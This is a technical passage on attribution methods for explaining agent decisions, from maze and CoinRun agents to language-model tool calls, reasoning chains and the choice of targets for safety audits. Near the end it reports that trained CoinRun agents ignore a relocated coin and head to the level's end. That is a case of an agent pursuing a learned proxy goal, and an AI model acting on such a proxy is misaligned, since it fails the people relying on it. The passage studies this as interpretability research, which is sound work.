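In the maze network with 15 outputs, the way researchers summarise the outputs changes how strong a finding looks. Mini and colleagues identified 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network that seemed to track the location of the cheese. To test this, they replaced those channels' activations with ones from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing.

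| Measure | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Decision squares where the most probable action changed (200 mazes) | 40% | 11% |
| Average change in action probabilities, all free squares (30 mazes) | 1.26% | 0.88% |
| The same average for 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.54% | 0.60% |

In the first row, only about a quarter of the effect remains when the cheese's location matches, so the channels seem to mainly carry that location. In the second row, 70% of the effect remains, which would suggest that they mostly carry something else.

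The average change is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Whether the most probable action changes also depends on how far it leads the others. If one action leads another by 0.02, moving 0.01 of probability from the first to the second is enough to tie them, but if the lead is 0.9, moving 0.4 doesn't change their order.

The rows also cover different states. The cheese's location matters most at decision squares, but the average includes every free square, even those in corridors, where the agent may go the same way wherever the cheese is. If a maze had 100 free squares and 40% of the probability moved at only three of them, the average would be 1.2%. The published figures therefore can't show how much of the contrast comes from the summary rather than the squares. Computing both measures on both sets of squares would separate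 the two effects.

Mini and colleagues expected a clearer difference in the averages. They point out that the measure doesn't distinguish many small changes from a few pivotal ones, and that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects.

Both measures also depend on the grouping. Merging outputs can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it, because gains and losses within a group cancel. Merging can also change the most probable choice. If three left outputs have probability 0.2 each and up has 0.4, up is the most probable output until merging gives left a total of 0.6.

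### Testing explanations by intervention

When two targets give conflicting explanations, the analyst can change the feature and see what the agent does. In the small maze example, summed logits suggest that the agent would go left more often without the cheese, but the log-odds suggest the opposite. Removing the cheese lowers the probability of going left from 0.954 to 0.866, as the log-odds suggested.

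This test favours the log-odds partly by design, because it measures how often the agent goes left. An analyst who wanted to know whether the cheese raises a typical left logit would use a different measure and might prefer the balance. An intervention can show which explanation predicts a given outcome, but the analyst has to choose the outcome.

Researchers studying the nine-output CoinRun agent chose to explain its estimate of its chance of success, which doesn't depend on how the outputs are grouped. They used integrated gradients to find which hidden-layer features affected this estimate. One feature responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. They then made versions of the network with weights edited so that later layers could no longer use one of these features, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

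| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures that the explanation predicted, which is strong evidence that the network uses these features to avoid those dangers. A collision counts as a failure whichever output led to it, so counting failures doesn't require deciding whether "up-right" belongs with "up" or with "right". The edits removed only part of the agent's ability to see buzzsaws. When the researchers made the saws invisible to the original agent, they caused it to fail on 32.20% of levels, so the network must have other ways to detect them.

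Interventions like these support an explanation of what the network uses in general, but not of why the agent jumped in one particular frame. To explain that, the analyst has to change the feature in that frame and look at the output probabilities, and the result again depends on how the outputs are grouped.

The effect of a single intervention can also differ from a correct attribution, because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many sets of other features. The wall in the maze has a log-odds credit of 0.39, but removing it while the cheese is present lowers the probability of going left only from 0.954 to 0.953. Removing the wall would have a larger effect if the cheese were absent.

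Attributions can be poor predictors of the effects of interventions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares scores from an attribution method called RelP with the effects of ablation, which means removing the part that received the score. The median rank correlation was 0.18 for the language model Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.16 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. If an agent's attributions predict the effects of interventions this poorly, agreement between groupings is little evidence that the attributions are accurate.

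### What an attribution can establish

Even with a well-chosen target, an attribution method can give an input the same credit in two agents that respond differently to a small change in it. Suppose two driving agents see only their speed $s$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual speed of 1. The first agent's log-odds of braking are $s$. The second's are $3s$ up to a speed of 0.5 and $2 - s$ above it. Both rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual speed, so speed gets a credit of 1 in both. But if the speed increases slightly from 1, the first agent becomes more likely to brake and the second less likely.

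Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a test between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls with a feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's chances of being right in the worst case under each hypothesis. For any method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity, including the Shapley value and integrated gradients,

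$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Guessing by coin toss is as accurate as using the attribution to infer how a model behaves near the input. The proof constructs two models that behave differently there, then adjusts them farther from the input until their attributions match. It requires a baseline with values outside the neighbourhood of the input and a model class flexible enough to allow these adjustments. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and their behaviour can be inferred from the attribution.

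The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

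Attribution can reasonably be defended here, because the credits are meant only to divide the difference between the baseline and the input, and they do that correctly for both driving agents. But people often read more into them. For example, the paper quotes a study of clinical trials that concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

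Better action groups can't solve this problem, because the theorem applies to any target, including the log-odds. The theorem covers features that can vary gradually, but a similar problem arises with features that are only present or absent. Suppose a target is 0 with neither of two features, 3 with only the first, 0 with only the second and −1 with both. The first feature's Shapley value is positive, $\tfrac12[3 + (-1)] = 1$, yet removing that feature from the full input raises the target from −1 to 0.

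The sign condition derived above rules out this case because it requires the feature to raise the group's log-odds whichever other features are present, including when all of them are, as in the full input. It can guarantee this because it uses the logits for every set of features, not just the final credit. It does not cover feature values between the baseline and the input, or beyond them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. In one example, they ask whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the features do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For an agent, researchers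 can use the same runs to answer the question for any grouping of the outputs.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) requires an explanation to provide information about the model beyond its prediction. One of its examples of failure is the gradient of a function made up of flat steps. A gradient explanation of an agent's choice would fail in this way if the target were 1 when left is the most probable action and 0 otherwise, because the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, whatever the agent had learned.

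*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. If two equally good models rely on different members of a correlated pair, a faithful ranking changes between the models, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. Where retraining is practical, an analyst can compare rankings across several trained copies of the agent while keeping the target fixed. If these rankings differ as much as those from different groupings, settling on one grouping won't make the ranking reliable.

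## Grouping the choices of language-model agents

An analyst can list all of a game agent's outputs because they are entries in a single layer. An agent built on a language model writes its actions as text, such as a call to a refund tool with an order number and an amount. The group "issue a refund" contains every string that the surrounding software would carry out as a refund, which is too many to list.

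### Actions written one token at a time

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a softmax over one logit per token in the vocabulary gives the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a string $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, given a prompt $x$, is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The string has a probability but no logit of its own, because each step has a separate softmax. An analyst who sums the raw logits of its tokens also sums the log-normalisers of all the steps, so the shift problem of summed logits occurs once per token. The shift can be large, since *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports raw logits of around −100 in the language model GPT-2. The paper subtracts the mean logit or uses a logit difference to keep this offset out of what it explains.

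An agent can express the same action with many different strings. A tool call with five named arguments can list them in 120 orders, and an optional space after each of the five colons brings the total to 3,840 strings. If one argument is the text of an email, the number of strings has no practical limit.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the resulting problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. If "computer" is the listed answer, a model may put part of its probability on "PC", and a wrong answer can then get the highest probability among the listed answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't happen if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. For example, if the listed answers have probabilities 0.52 and 0.38, the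 remaining 0.10 can't close the gap of 0.14.

A similar bound holds for attributions. If an analyst adds up the probabilities of only a tool's most common spellings, and the total probability of unlisted strings never exceeds $\epsilon$ on any altered prompt, each payoff is too low by between 0 and $\epsilon$. Each marginal contribution is therefore off by at most $\epsilon$, and so is each Shapley value. The analyst can measure $\epsilon$ by subtracting the probabilities of all listed strings from 1.

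### The token where two calls part

The target that requires the least compute is the logit of the first token that distinguishes one action from another. Some models begin every tool call with the same special marker, so the marker's probability is already the total probability of calling any tool.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used this marker to study the language model Qwen3-8B. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and kept only pairs where the verb decided whether the model called a tool or answered in text. They then averaged the difference in the model's internal state at one layer across 300 of these pairs. Adding this average difference to the model's internal state on the "discuss" prompts raised the marker's logit by an average of 7.39 and produced a tool call every time.

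In longer conversations with 16 to 43 tools, the same addition raised the logit by 19.42, but the model switched to a tool call in only 70% of cases. A raw logit doesn't show how far ahead the competing logits are or how they change, so a larger rise can have a smaller effect on behaviour.

If the baseline leaves out the instructions that show how to format a tool call, they may get most of the credit for any call. With the full prompt, the model called a tool with probability 0.849 on neutral requests. Without the format instructions, the probability fell below one in a million. An analyst who wants to know what in the user's request led to the call should keep these instructions in the baseline.

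An analyst can't use the marker to explain which tool the model chose. That requires the tool's name, and the names of different tools often begin the same way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested a list of 15 tools, four of which had names beginning with "get", such as `get_weather` and `get_news`. They tried to switch the model from each tool to every other tool by changing its internal state once, just before it wrote the name. At the last layer, this change affects only the first token of the name.

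The 15 tools form 210 ordered pairs. This method cannot produce the 12 switches among the four "get" tools, and it can switch from each of the other 11 tools to at most one of those four, which rules out another 33. For the three best models, 161 to 163 of the remaining 165 switches succeeded. With 150 tools, the success rate was near 100% when only the first token had to match, but 20–25% when the full name had to match.

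The first token also predicted errors poorly. Wu and colleagues ranked tool calls by the margin between the top two candidates and checked whether the wrong calls had small margins. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the margin between first tokens scored 0.56 to 0.62 across three models, while the margin between full names scored 0.84 to 0.89. However, each model made only 10 to 19 wrong calls, and on this benchmark the model's first token was rarely part of a tool name.

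If two tool names share a beginning, the analyst can write the shared part into the prompt and compare the logits of the next token. This explains why the model wrote `get_news` rather than `get_weather` once it had written "get", but not why it wrote "get".

### Two tools with four spellings and one

Suppose an office agent can search its files or send an email. The software accepts four spellings of the search call, which differ in their first token through a capital letter, a leading space or a quotation mark, and one spelling of the email call. Once the agent has written the first token, the rest of the call is certain. Let $f$ be 1 if the request contains the word "find", let $s$ be 1 if it contains "send", and let the logits be

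$$z_{\text{search},k} = f - \ln 4 \quad (k = 1, \dots, 4), \qquad z_{\text{email}} = s.$$

With neither word, the four search spellings have a probability of 1/8 each and the email call has 1/2, so the tools are equally likely. With both words, every logit rises by 1 and the tools are still equally likely. However, the summed logits for search rise by 4 and the logit for email rises by 1, only because search has more spellings. An analyst who compared these increases would wrongly conclude that the request pushed the agent mainly towards searching.

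These are the Shapley values for a request that contains both words:

| Target | "find" | "send" | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of one search spelling | 1 | 0 | the other spellings, and competition from email |
| Summed logits of the search spellings | 4 | 0 | how often the agent uses each spelling, and competition from email |
| Summed search logits minus the email logit | 4 | −1 | how often the agent uses each spelling |
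| Summed probability of the search spellings | 0.23 | −0.23 | large changes in the odds near 0 and 1 |
| Log-odds of search against email | 1 | −1 | any third tool, and the option of calling none |

As with the maze agent's duplicate outputs, merging the search spellings into one would turn the 4s into 1s and leave the last two rows unchanged. Replacing logits with log-probabilities removes the shift problem, but the number of spellings still affects the credit. Each search spelling's log-probability gives "find" a credit of 0.5, so summing over the four spellings gives it 2, while "send" gets only 0.5 for the email call.

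An analyst can also estimate the summed probability by sampling. The analyst has the agent complete the same prompt many times, sorts the completions by what the software would do with them, and uses the share that are searches as the estimate. This needs no list of spellings, but it is noisy. With 400 completions per prompt and a probability near 0.5, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 0.035, so a marginal contribution of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. If an action has a probability of one in ten thousand, the analyst needs about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and if it never appears, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity. A sensible compromise is to sample to find the common spellings, then compute their exact probabilities.

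### Explaining the exact string

A common shortcut is to explain the one string that the agent actually wrote. Its log-probability has three parts:

$$\ln p(y) = \ln P(\text{tool}) + \ln P(\text{arguments} \mid \text{tool}) + \ln P(\text{spelling} \mid \text{tool, arguments}).$$

By linearity, a feature's credit is the sum of its credits for the three parts. Suppose a stored memory of praise for past refunds raises the probability of calling the refund tool from 0.3 to 0.6, while an instruction to write compact code raises the probability of the spelling used from 0.2 to 0.8. If neither affects the other parts, the memory's credit is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and the instruction's is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The instruction therefore ranks first in an explanation of the refund, although it did not affect whether the agent issued one.

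Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use the exact string as their target. They reveal an agent's history to the model one step at a time and credit each step with the change it makes to the log-probability of the final action. Unlike a Shapley value, this uses a single order of joining, the one in which events happened. They then score the sentences within an important step by adding two numbers:

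- *Drop* is the log-probability of the action given the full history up to that step, minus its log-probability without the sentence.
- *Hold* is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full history up to that step.

The full-history terms cancel, so the score simply compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

The method was tried on eight invented cases with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The step with the highest score was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. That message is a plausible explanation for the recommendation, but eight cases built around a known cause can't show how often formatting would distort the scores in ordinary use.

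Long strings have low probabilities, so some researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) scores candidate tool names this way and applies a softmax to the scores. The top-scoring name can differ from the one the model is most likely to write. For example, a four-token name whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of 0.0625, but it outscores a one-token name with probability 0.4.

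Chen also found that attention, which measures how much the model draws on each part of the prompt, is a poor explanation of the choice. In 198 cases where the model picked the wrong tool, the correct tool's description received the most attention 80% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. Moving that description to the front of the list fixed 18% of the errors, while increasing the attention to it fixed 91%.

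### All valid years against all invalid years

In an early study of a group of tokens, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the smallest version of GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any ending above 32 makes sense. With $Y$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of ending $y$, their target was

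$$\sum_{y > Y} p_y - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y.$$

They could list the group because they had chosen years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens. They excluded start years such as 1700, which GPT-2 encodes as a single token.

The target averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. To find the parts of the model responsible, Hanna and colleagues replaced the inputs of one part at a time with those from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A part that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and the target falls. They found that a few attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, pick up the start year. Later layers 8 to 11 use it, and layers 9 and 10 directly raise the logits of the years above it. The target was still 72.7%, about 89% of the original, when only these parts and their connections received the real start year, but fell to −36.6% when only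 the rest of the model received it.

The numbers of valid and invalid endings change with the start year. If the war began in 1790, there are 9 valid endings and 91 invalid ones, so the invalid endings would dominate a comparison of summed logits. Using probabilities avoids this problem, but the probability difference still depends on group size when a model can't distinguish valid endings from invalid ones. A model that gave all 100 endings equal probability would score 78% for a start year ending in 10 and −82% for one ending in 90. These effects nearly cancel over the full range of start years.

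The target also counts all valid years equally, so a model that always answered 99 would score 100% without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. This difference was 6% for the full model and 8% for the parts they had found.

### Choosing the alternatives

When people ask why someone did something, they usually have an alternative in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of someone who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea.

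Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to language models. They explained the difference between the model's outputs for the token it predicted and for an alternative, or foil. GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation attributed this prediction mostly to the last word, "from", since it requires a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive explanation highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking".

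Ten graduate students then tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With two kinds of ordinary explanation they reached 64.0% and 63.1%, and with the contrastive versions 65.6% and 64.6%. Adding a foil improved accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Their clustering experiment is more useful for grouping outputs. They explained the model's choice of common words over each of 10,000 foils, then grouped foils with similar explanations. When the target was "he", one cluster contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When the target was "man", one cluster contained inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass".

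Such clusters are good candidates for merging. As with the group log-odds, the gradient of a contrast with a set of foils is an average of the gradients for the individual foils, weighted by their probabilities. If those gradients are similar, the average is close to each of them whatever the weights, so merging the foils loses little. An analyst could cluster an agent's tools in the same way before comparing the chosen tool with a group of others.

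Later methods extend contrasts beyond single tokens. *CELL your Model* (2024) explains whole responses and lets the user choose the function that scores the difference between two responses. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that push it along the direction separating two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

Attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model influence each other and its output, can start from several tokens at once. *ADAG* (2026), which works mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, starts by default from the five tokens with the highest logits, regardless of which actions they belong to. In the office example, a graph that started from the top two tokens would include all of the email tool's probability but only a quarter of the search tool's. Grouping the spellings before choosing the starting tokens would avoid this.

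### Tools and agents as players

Other methods score the whole response rather than individual tokens. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the available tools as players. The score for a set of tools is the similarity between the agent's response with those tools and its response with all of them. A separate model measures this similarity by representing the meaning of each response as a list of numbers. Different spellings of the same answer then get similar scores, so there is no need to list the variants.

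In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing the tool with the highest Shapley value reduced the similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the one with the lowest reduced it by 0.05. This check is partly circular because the Shapley values come from the same similarity measure. Responses that score as similar in meaning can also describe different actions. For example, "I have issued the refund" and "I have not issued the refund" share nearly all their words.

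With teams of agents, the choice of payoff can matter more than the choice of method for dividing it among them. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Shapley values, Owen values and Myerson values, the last of which account for which agents can communicate. Their rankings of the agents agreed closely, with correlations between 0.76 and 1.0.

They then replaced the model behind one agent at a time in a team of medical agents. The agents' ranking nearly reversed when the payoff changed from diagnostic accuracy to a score for ethical reasoning. For example, replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. The two scores came from different sets of questions, which may explain part of the reversal.

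*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026) instead treats segments of the model's own text as the players and divides a reward among them. It scores only runs of consecutive segments, because skipping segments can produce nonsense. Ten segments form 55 such runs but 1,023 non-empty sets. Each segment's share of the reward shows how much it contributed, but not what in the prompt led the model to write it.

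### Reasoning before the action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. By the time such an agent writes the tool's name, its reasoning may already contain "I should issue a refund". An attribution at that step will credit mostly those words and give little credit to the parts of the prompt that led to them. Gong and colleagues avoided this by turning off Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode.

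For a prompt $x$ and an action group $G$, the total probability is a sum over every possible piece of reasoning $r$:

$$P_G(x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, P_G(x, r),$$

where $P_G(x,r)$ is the probability of the group once the agent has written $r$. The product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P_G}{\partial x_i} = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, \frac{\partial P_G(x,r)}{\partial x_i} + \sum_r P_G(x,r)\, \frac{\partial p(r \mid x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

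The first sum is the feature's direct effect on the action, and the second is its effect through the reasoning. A single-step attribution keeps one piece of reasoning fixed, so it leaves out the second sum.

Suppose that the memory of praised refunds raises the probability that the agent's reasoning concludes in favour of a refund from 0.1 to 0.8, and that the agent always follows its reasoning. If the reasoning is held fixed, removing the memory doesn't change the agent's choice, so the memory receives zero attribution. If the agent instead reasons again each time, the memory raises the probability of a refund by 0.7.

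Nobody can add up all possible reasoning, but an analyst can sample it. Let $\tau$ be a sampled text that includes both reasoning and action, and let $J(\tau)$ be 1 if the action belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Since the derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\ln p$,

$$\frac{\partial P_G}{\partial x_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[J(\tau)\, \frac{\partial \ln p(\tau \mid x)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

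An analyst can estimate the gradient for a group of actions with the policy gradient method used to train agents by reinforcement learning. The analyst samples many texts, computes the gradient of each one's log-probability, and averages the gradients of the texts whose action falls in the group. Because the analyst only has to recognise a refund after the agent has written it, there is no need to list every possible wording in advance.

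*Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* proposes combining this estimate with integrated gradients by sampling new reasoning at several points between a baseline and the actual state. The proposal was posted online, and its author had not implemented it. A commenter objected that small changes early in a long text might have unpredictable effects later. The author conceded that the estimates could be noisy and that running the model many times with and without a given part might work better.

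Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, used a similar method to find the internal parts of language models that matter for solving mathematics problems. Their $J$ measured either the correctness of the final answer or the length of the reasoning. They tested their selection by amplifying the highest-scoring parts and observing how the model's reasoning changed. The same method could explain an action group if $J$ recorded the agent's action, but it would assign credit to parts of the model, not to features of the prompt.

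Resampling is simpler for features of the prompt. Eight features have 256 subsets, so sampling 400 completions for each subset would take 102,400 runs of the agent. That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible for one important decision, and resampling requires no access to the model's internals.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that needs less computation because it keeps the written reasoning and estimates how the log-probability of each step depends on the steps before it. On five datasets and four models, its attributions matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods. An analyst could use these estimates to trace an action back through the reasoning to the prompt. But each estimate applies to the exact wording of a step, so a feature that only changes how the agent phrases the same thought would still receive attribution.

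## Choosing an aggregation for a safety audit

A safety audit usually starts with a question about behaviour, such as why an agent deleted a customer's files. The auditor must turn that question into a target before running any attribution method, and a target that suits one question can hide the answer to another.

| Audit question | Target |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent do this kind of thing? | Group log-odds |
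| What changed the risk of it? | Group probability |
| Why this and not that? | Log-odds contrast between two named groups |
| Could anything push the agent towards a rare harmful action? | Log-odds of that action alone |
| Which internal parts write to these outputs? | Logit contrast with weights that sum to zero |

All five ignore shifts common to every logit, which summed logits don't.

### Why the agent did it

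Incident reviews examine actions the agent has already taken, often ones it was nearly certain to take. Suppose an agent wiped a directory with probability 0.9999, and the probability would have been 0.99 without a certain instruction in its prompt. The instruction raised the probability by only 0.0099 but multiplied the odds by 101, so its log-odds credit is 4.6. This credit doesn't depend on how many equivalent delete commands share that probability.

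Log-odds can mislead if the agent always takes its most probable output instead of sampling. Suppose three left outputs have probability 0.2 each and up has 0.4. The log-odds of going left are 0.41, but the agent always goes up. Its choice depends on the largest logit, so a better attribution target is the largest left logit minus the largest logit outside the group, which is −0.69 here.

### What changed the risk

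Risk depends on how often harmful actions will happen. Over 1,000 similar decisions, a feature that raises the probability of a harmful action from 0.5 to 0.6 causes 100 more harmful actions. A feature that raises it from one in a million to one in ten thousand causes 0.1 more. Their log-odds credits are 0.41 and 4.6, so a log-odds ranking would put the second feature first, even though it adds far less risk.

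The group probability treats all members of the group as equally bad. If they aren't, the auditor can assign a damage $d_a$ to each output and explain the expected damage,

$$\sum_a d_a \pi_a.$$

Expected damage is the sum of the output probabilities, each weighted by the damage assigned to that output. By linearity, its credits are the same weighted sums of the credits for the individual outputs. The group probability is the special case in which every output in the group has damage 1 and every other output has damage 0. The damage values are a judgement, and the audit record should include them.

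### Why this and not that

If someone asks why an agent issued a refund rather than refusing one, the target is the contrast $\ln(P_G/P_H)$ between the two groups of actions. This contrast leaves out everything else the agent might have done, which suits the question but can surprise a reader.

Suppose a support agent issues a refund with probability 0.3, refuses with probability 0.3 and passes the case to a human with probability 0.4. An angry message raises the logit for passing the case on by 3 and the logit for a refund by 0.5. The agent now passes the case on with probability 0.910, issues a refund with probability 0.056 and refuses with probability 0.034. The message's attribution score is +0.5 for refunding rather than refusing, but −1.98 for refunding rather than doing anything else.

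Both credits are correct. To prevent misreading, the auditor should name both groups in the explanation and state their combined probability, which fell from 0.60 to 0.09. The person asking should also choose the alternative, because an audited company could choose one that makes an awkward feature look unimportant.

### A note that makes deletion likelier

A rare harmful action needs its own explanation. Suppose a file agent edits with probability 0.60, reads with probability 0.39 and deletes with probability 0.01, and an analyst groups edit and delete as "changing files". Adding a note to the input raises delete's logit by 2, lowers edit's by 0.15 and leaves read's unchanged. The probability of deleting rises to about 0.075, but the group's probability falls slightly, from 0.61 to about 0.60, so an explanation of the group alone would hide the note's effect on deletion.

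To find the new probabilities, multiply each old one by the exponential of its logit's change:

$$0.60\,e^{-0.15} = 0.516, \qquad 0.01\,e^{2} = 0.074, \qquad 0.39\,e^{0} = 0.390.$$

These values sum to 0.980. Dividing by the sum gives 0.527 for edit, 0.075 for delete and 0.398 for read. The agent is now 7.5 times as likely to delete, but the probability of "edit or delete" has fallen from 0.610 to 0.602.

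The note is the only thing that changed, so any attribution method that satisfies efficiency gives it the whole change in the target:

| Target | Credit of the note |
|---|---|
| Probability of edit or delete | −0.008 |
| Log-odds of edit or delete | −0.033 |
| Summed logits of edit and delete | +1.85 |
| Probability of delete | +0.065 |
| Log-odds of delete | +2.09 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the note makes the agent slightly more cautious with files. Edit holds 98.4% of the group's probability, so the change in the group's log-sum-exp is

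$$\ln\bigl(0.984\,e^{-0.15} + 0.016\,e^{2}\bigr) = -0.033.$$

A fall of only 0.113 in edit's logit would have been enough to cancel the rise of 2 in delete's.

The summed logits show the note's effect here because they weight delete and edit equally, but they are an unreliable sign that deletion has become more likely. If a different note raised delete's logit by 2 and lowered edit's by 2.5, the summed logits would fall by 0.5 while the probability of deletion rose to 0.144. If a third note raised edit's logit by 3 and lowered delete's by 1, the summed logits would rise by 2, more than for the first note, while deletion became about 34 times less likely. Explaining delete alone gives the right sign in all three cases.

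Expected damage also works if the auditor assigns each action a sensible damage value. With a damage of 1 for an edit and 100 for a deletion, the first note raises the expected damage from 1.6 to 8.1. But somebody must first identify deletion as the dangerous action, and they could then explain deletion separately instead.

A rare harmful action should be grouped only with its exact duplicates, such as another command that deletes the same file. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only backup are different actions, even if the agent uses the same tool for both.

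With many dangerous actions, the auditor can compute a credit for each feature and action, then look at the largest ones. Forty actions and 20 features give 800 credits. If these come from sampling, some of the largest will be large by chance, so the auditor should recompute the largest with fresh random draws. It also helps to list the action probabilities beside the credits, since a rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-odds credit of 6.9, more than three times that of the first note, but may never matter in practice.

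Attribution alone can't show whether *anything* could push the agent towards deletion, because it covers only features that differ between the baseline and the input. A note that is in neither gets no credit. The auditor first has to try many documents, messages and tool results to find inputs that raise delete's log-odds, and can then use attribution to find which part of each input raised them.

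### Which parts of the network write to the outputs

Auditors may also want to know which parts of a network make deletion more likely, for instance to monitor or remove them. In many networks, each part adds a vector to a running total, and the final layer computes the logits from that total. Let $h_j$ be the vector that part $j$ adds, $u_a$ the final layer's weights for output $a$, and $b_a$ a constant. Then $z_a = \sum_j u_a \cdot h_j + b_a$, and

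$$\sum_a \lambda_a z_a = \sum_j \Bigl(\sum_a \lambda_a u_a\Bigr) \cdot h_j + \sum_a \lambda_a b_a.$$

A weighted sum of logits splits into one term for each part, so each part's contribution is exact. Probabilities don't split this way, because the softmax makes one part's effect depend on the others. If a network rescales the total before the final layer, the analyst can hold the scale at its value for the input under study.

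The weights should sum to zero, or parts that raise or lower every logit together will seem important. Suppose the note changes what two parts of the file agent's network write:

| Part | Edit | Delete | Read | Delete minus read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −1.15 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −0.15 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Part B lowers all three logits by about the same amount, so removing it would hardly change the agent's behaviour. An auditor who looked only at delete's logit would wrongly conclude that part B works against deletion.

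To compare delete with both alternatives, the analyst can weight edit and read by their shares of the remaining probability, which are 0.606 and 0.394 without the note. Part A then contributes 2.00 and part B 0.09, for a total of 2.09, which matches the change in delete's log-odds to two decimal places. The match is this close because these shares barely change. Fixed weights become less accurate when the shares change a lot, as happened with the cheese in the maze.

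### Habits that attribution leaves out

None of these targets can explain a constant habit. Attribution divides up the change in output between the baseline and the input, so behavior that is the same for both receives no attribution, however the analyst groups the outputs.

Suppose a platform agent's log-odds of going right are $4 + 0.1c$, where $c$ is 1 if there is a coin on the right and 0 otherwise. The agent goes right with probability 0.982 without the coin and 0.984 with it. If the baseline is a screen without a coin, the coin gets a credit of 0.1 and nothing else gets any. A chart of the credits would suggest that the agent goes right because of the coin, since the 4 belongs to the baseline and has no bar.

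Trained CoinRun agents do tend to move right. In the normal game, the coin is always at the far right. Researchers trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, picking it up only by accident. The published nine-output agent, whose buzzsaw and enemy features had proved important for survival, did the same.

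On normal levels, attribution appeared to give the coin positive credit for the network's estimate of success, but it generally didn't when the coin had been moved. When the researchers tracked this estimate through one whole run, it rose much more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than when the agent saw the coin. The network doesn't use this estimate to choose its actions, so an explanation of the estimate may not hold for the actions.

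A commenter with detailed knowledge of the original CoinRun analysis agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the attribution evidence:

- The altered levels came from a newer version of CoinRun than the one the agent had trained on, so more had changed than the coin's position.
- The researchers used the altered levels both to choose which internal features to examine and to compute their credits. A coin feature could still have had some credit but dropped out of the selection.
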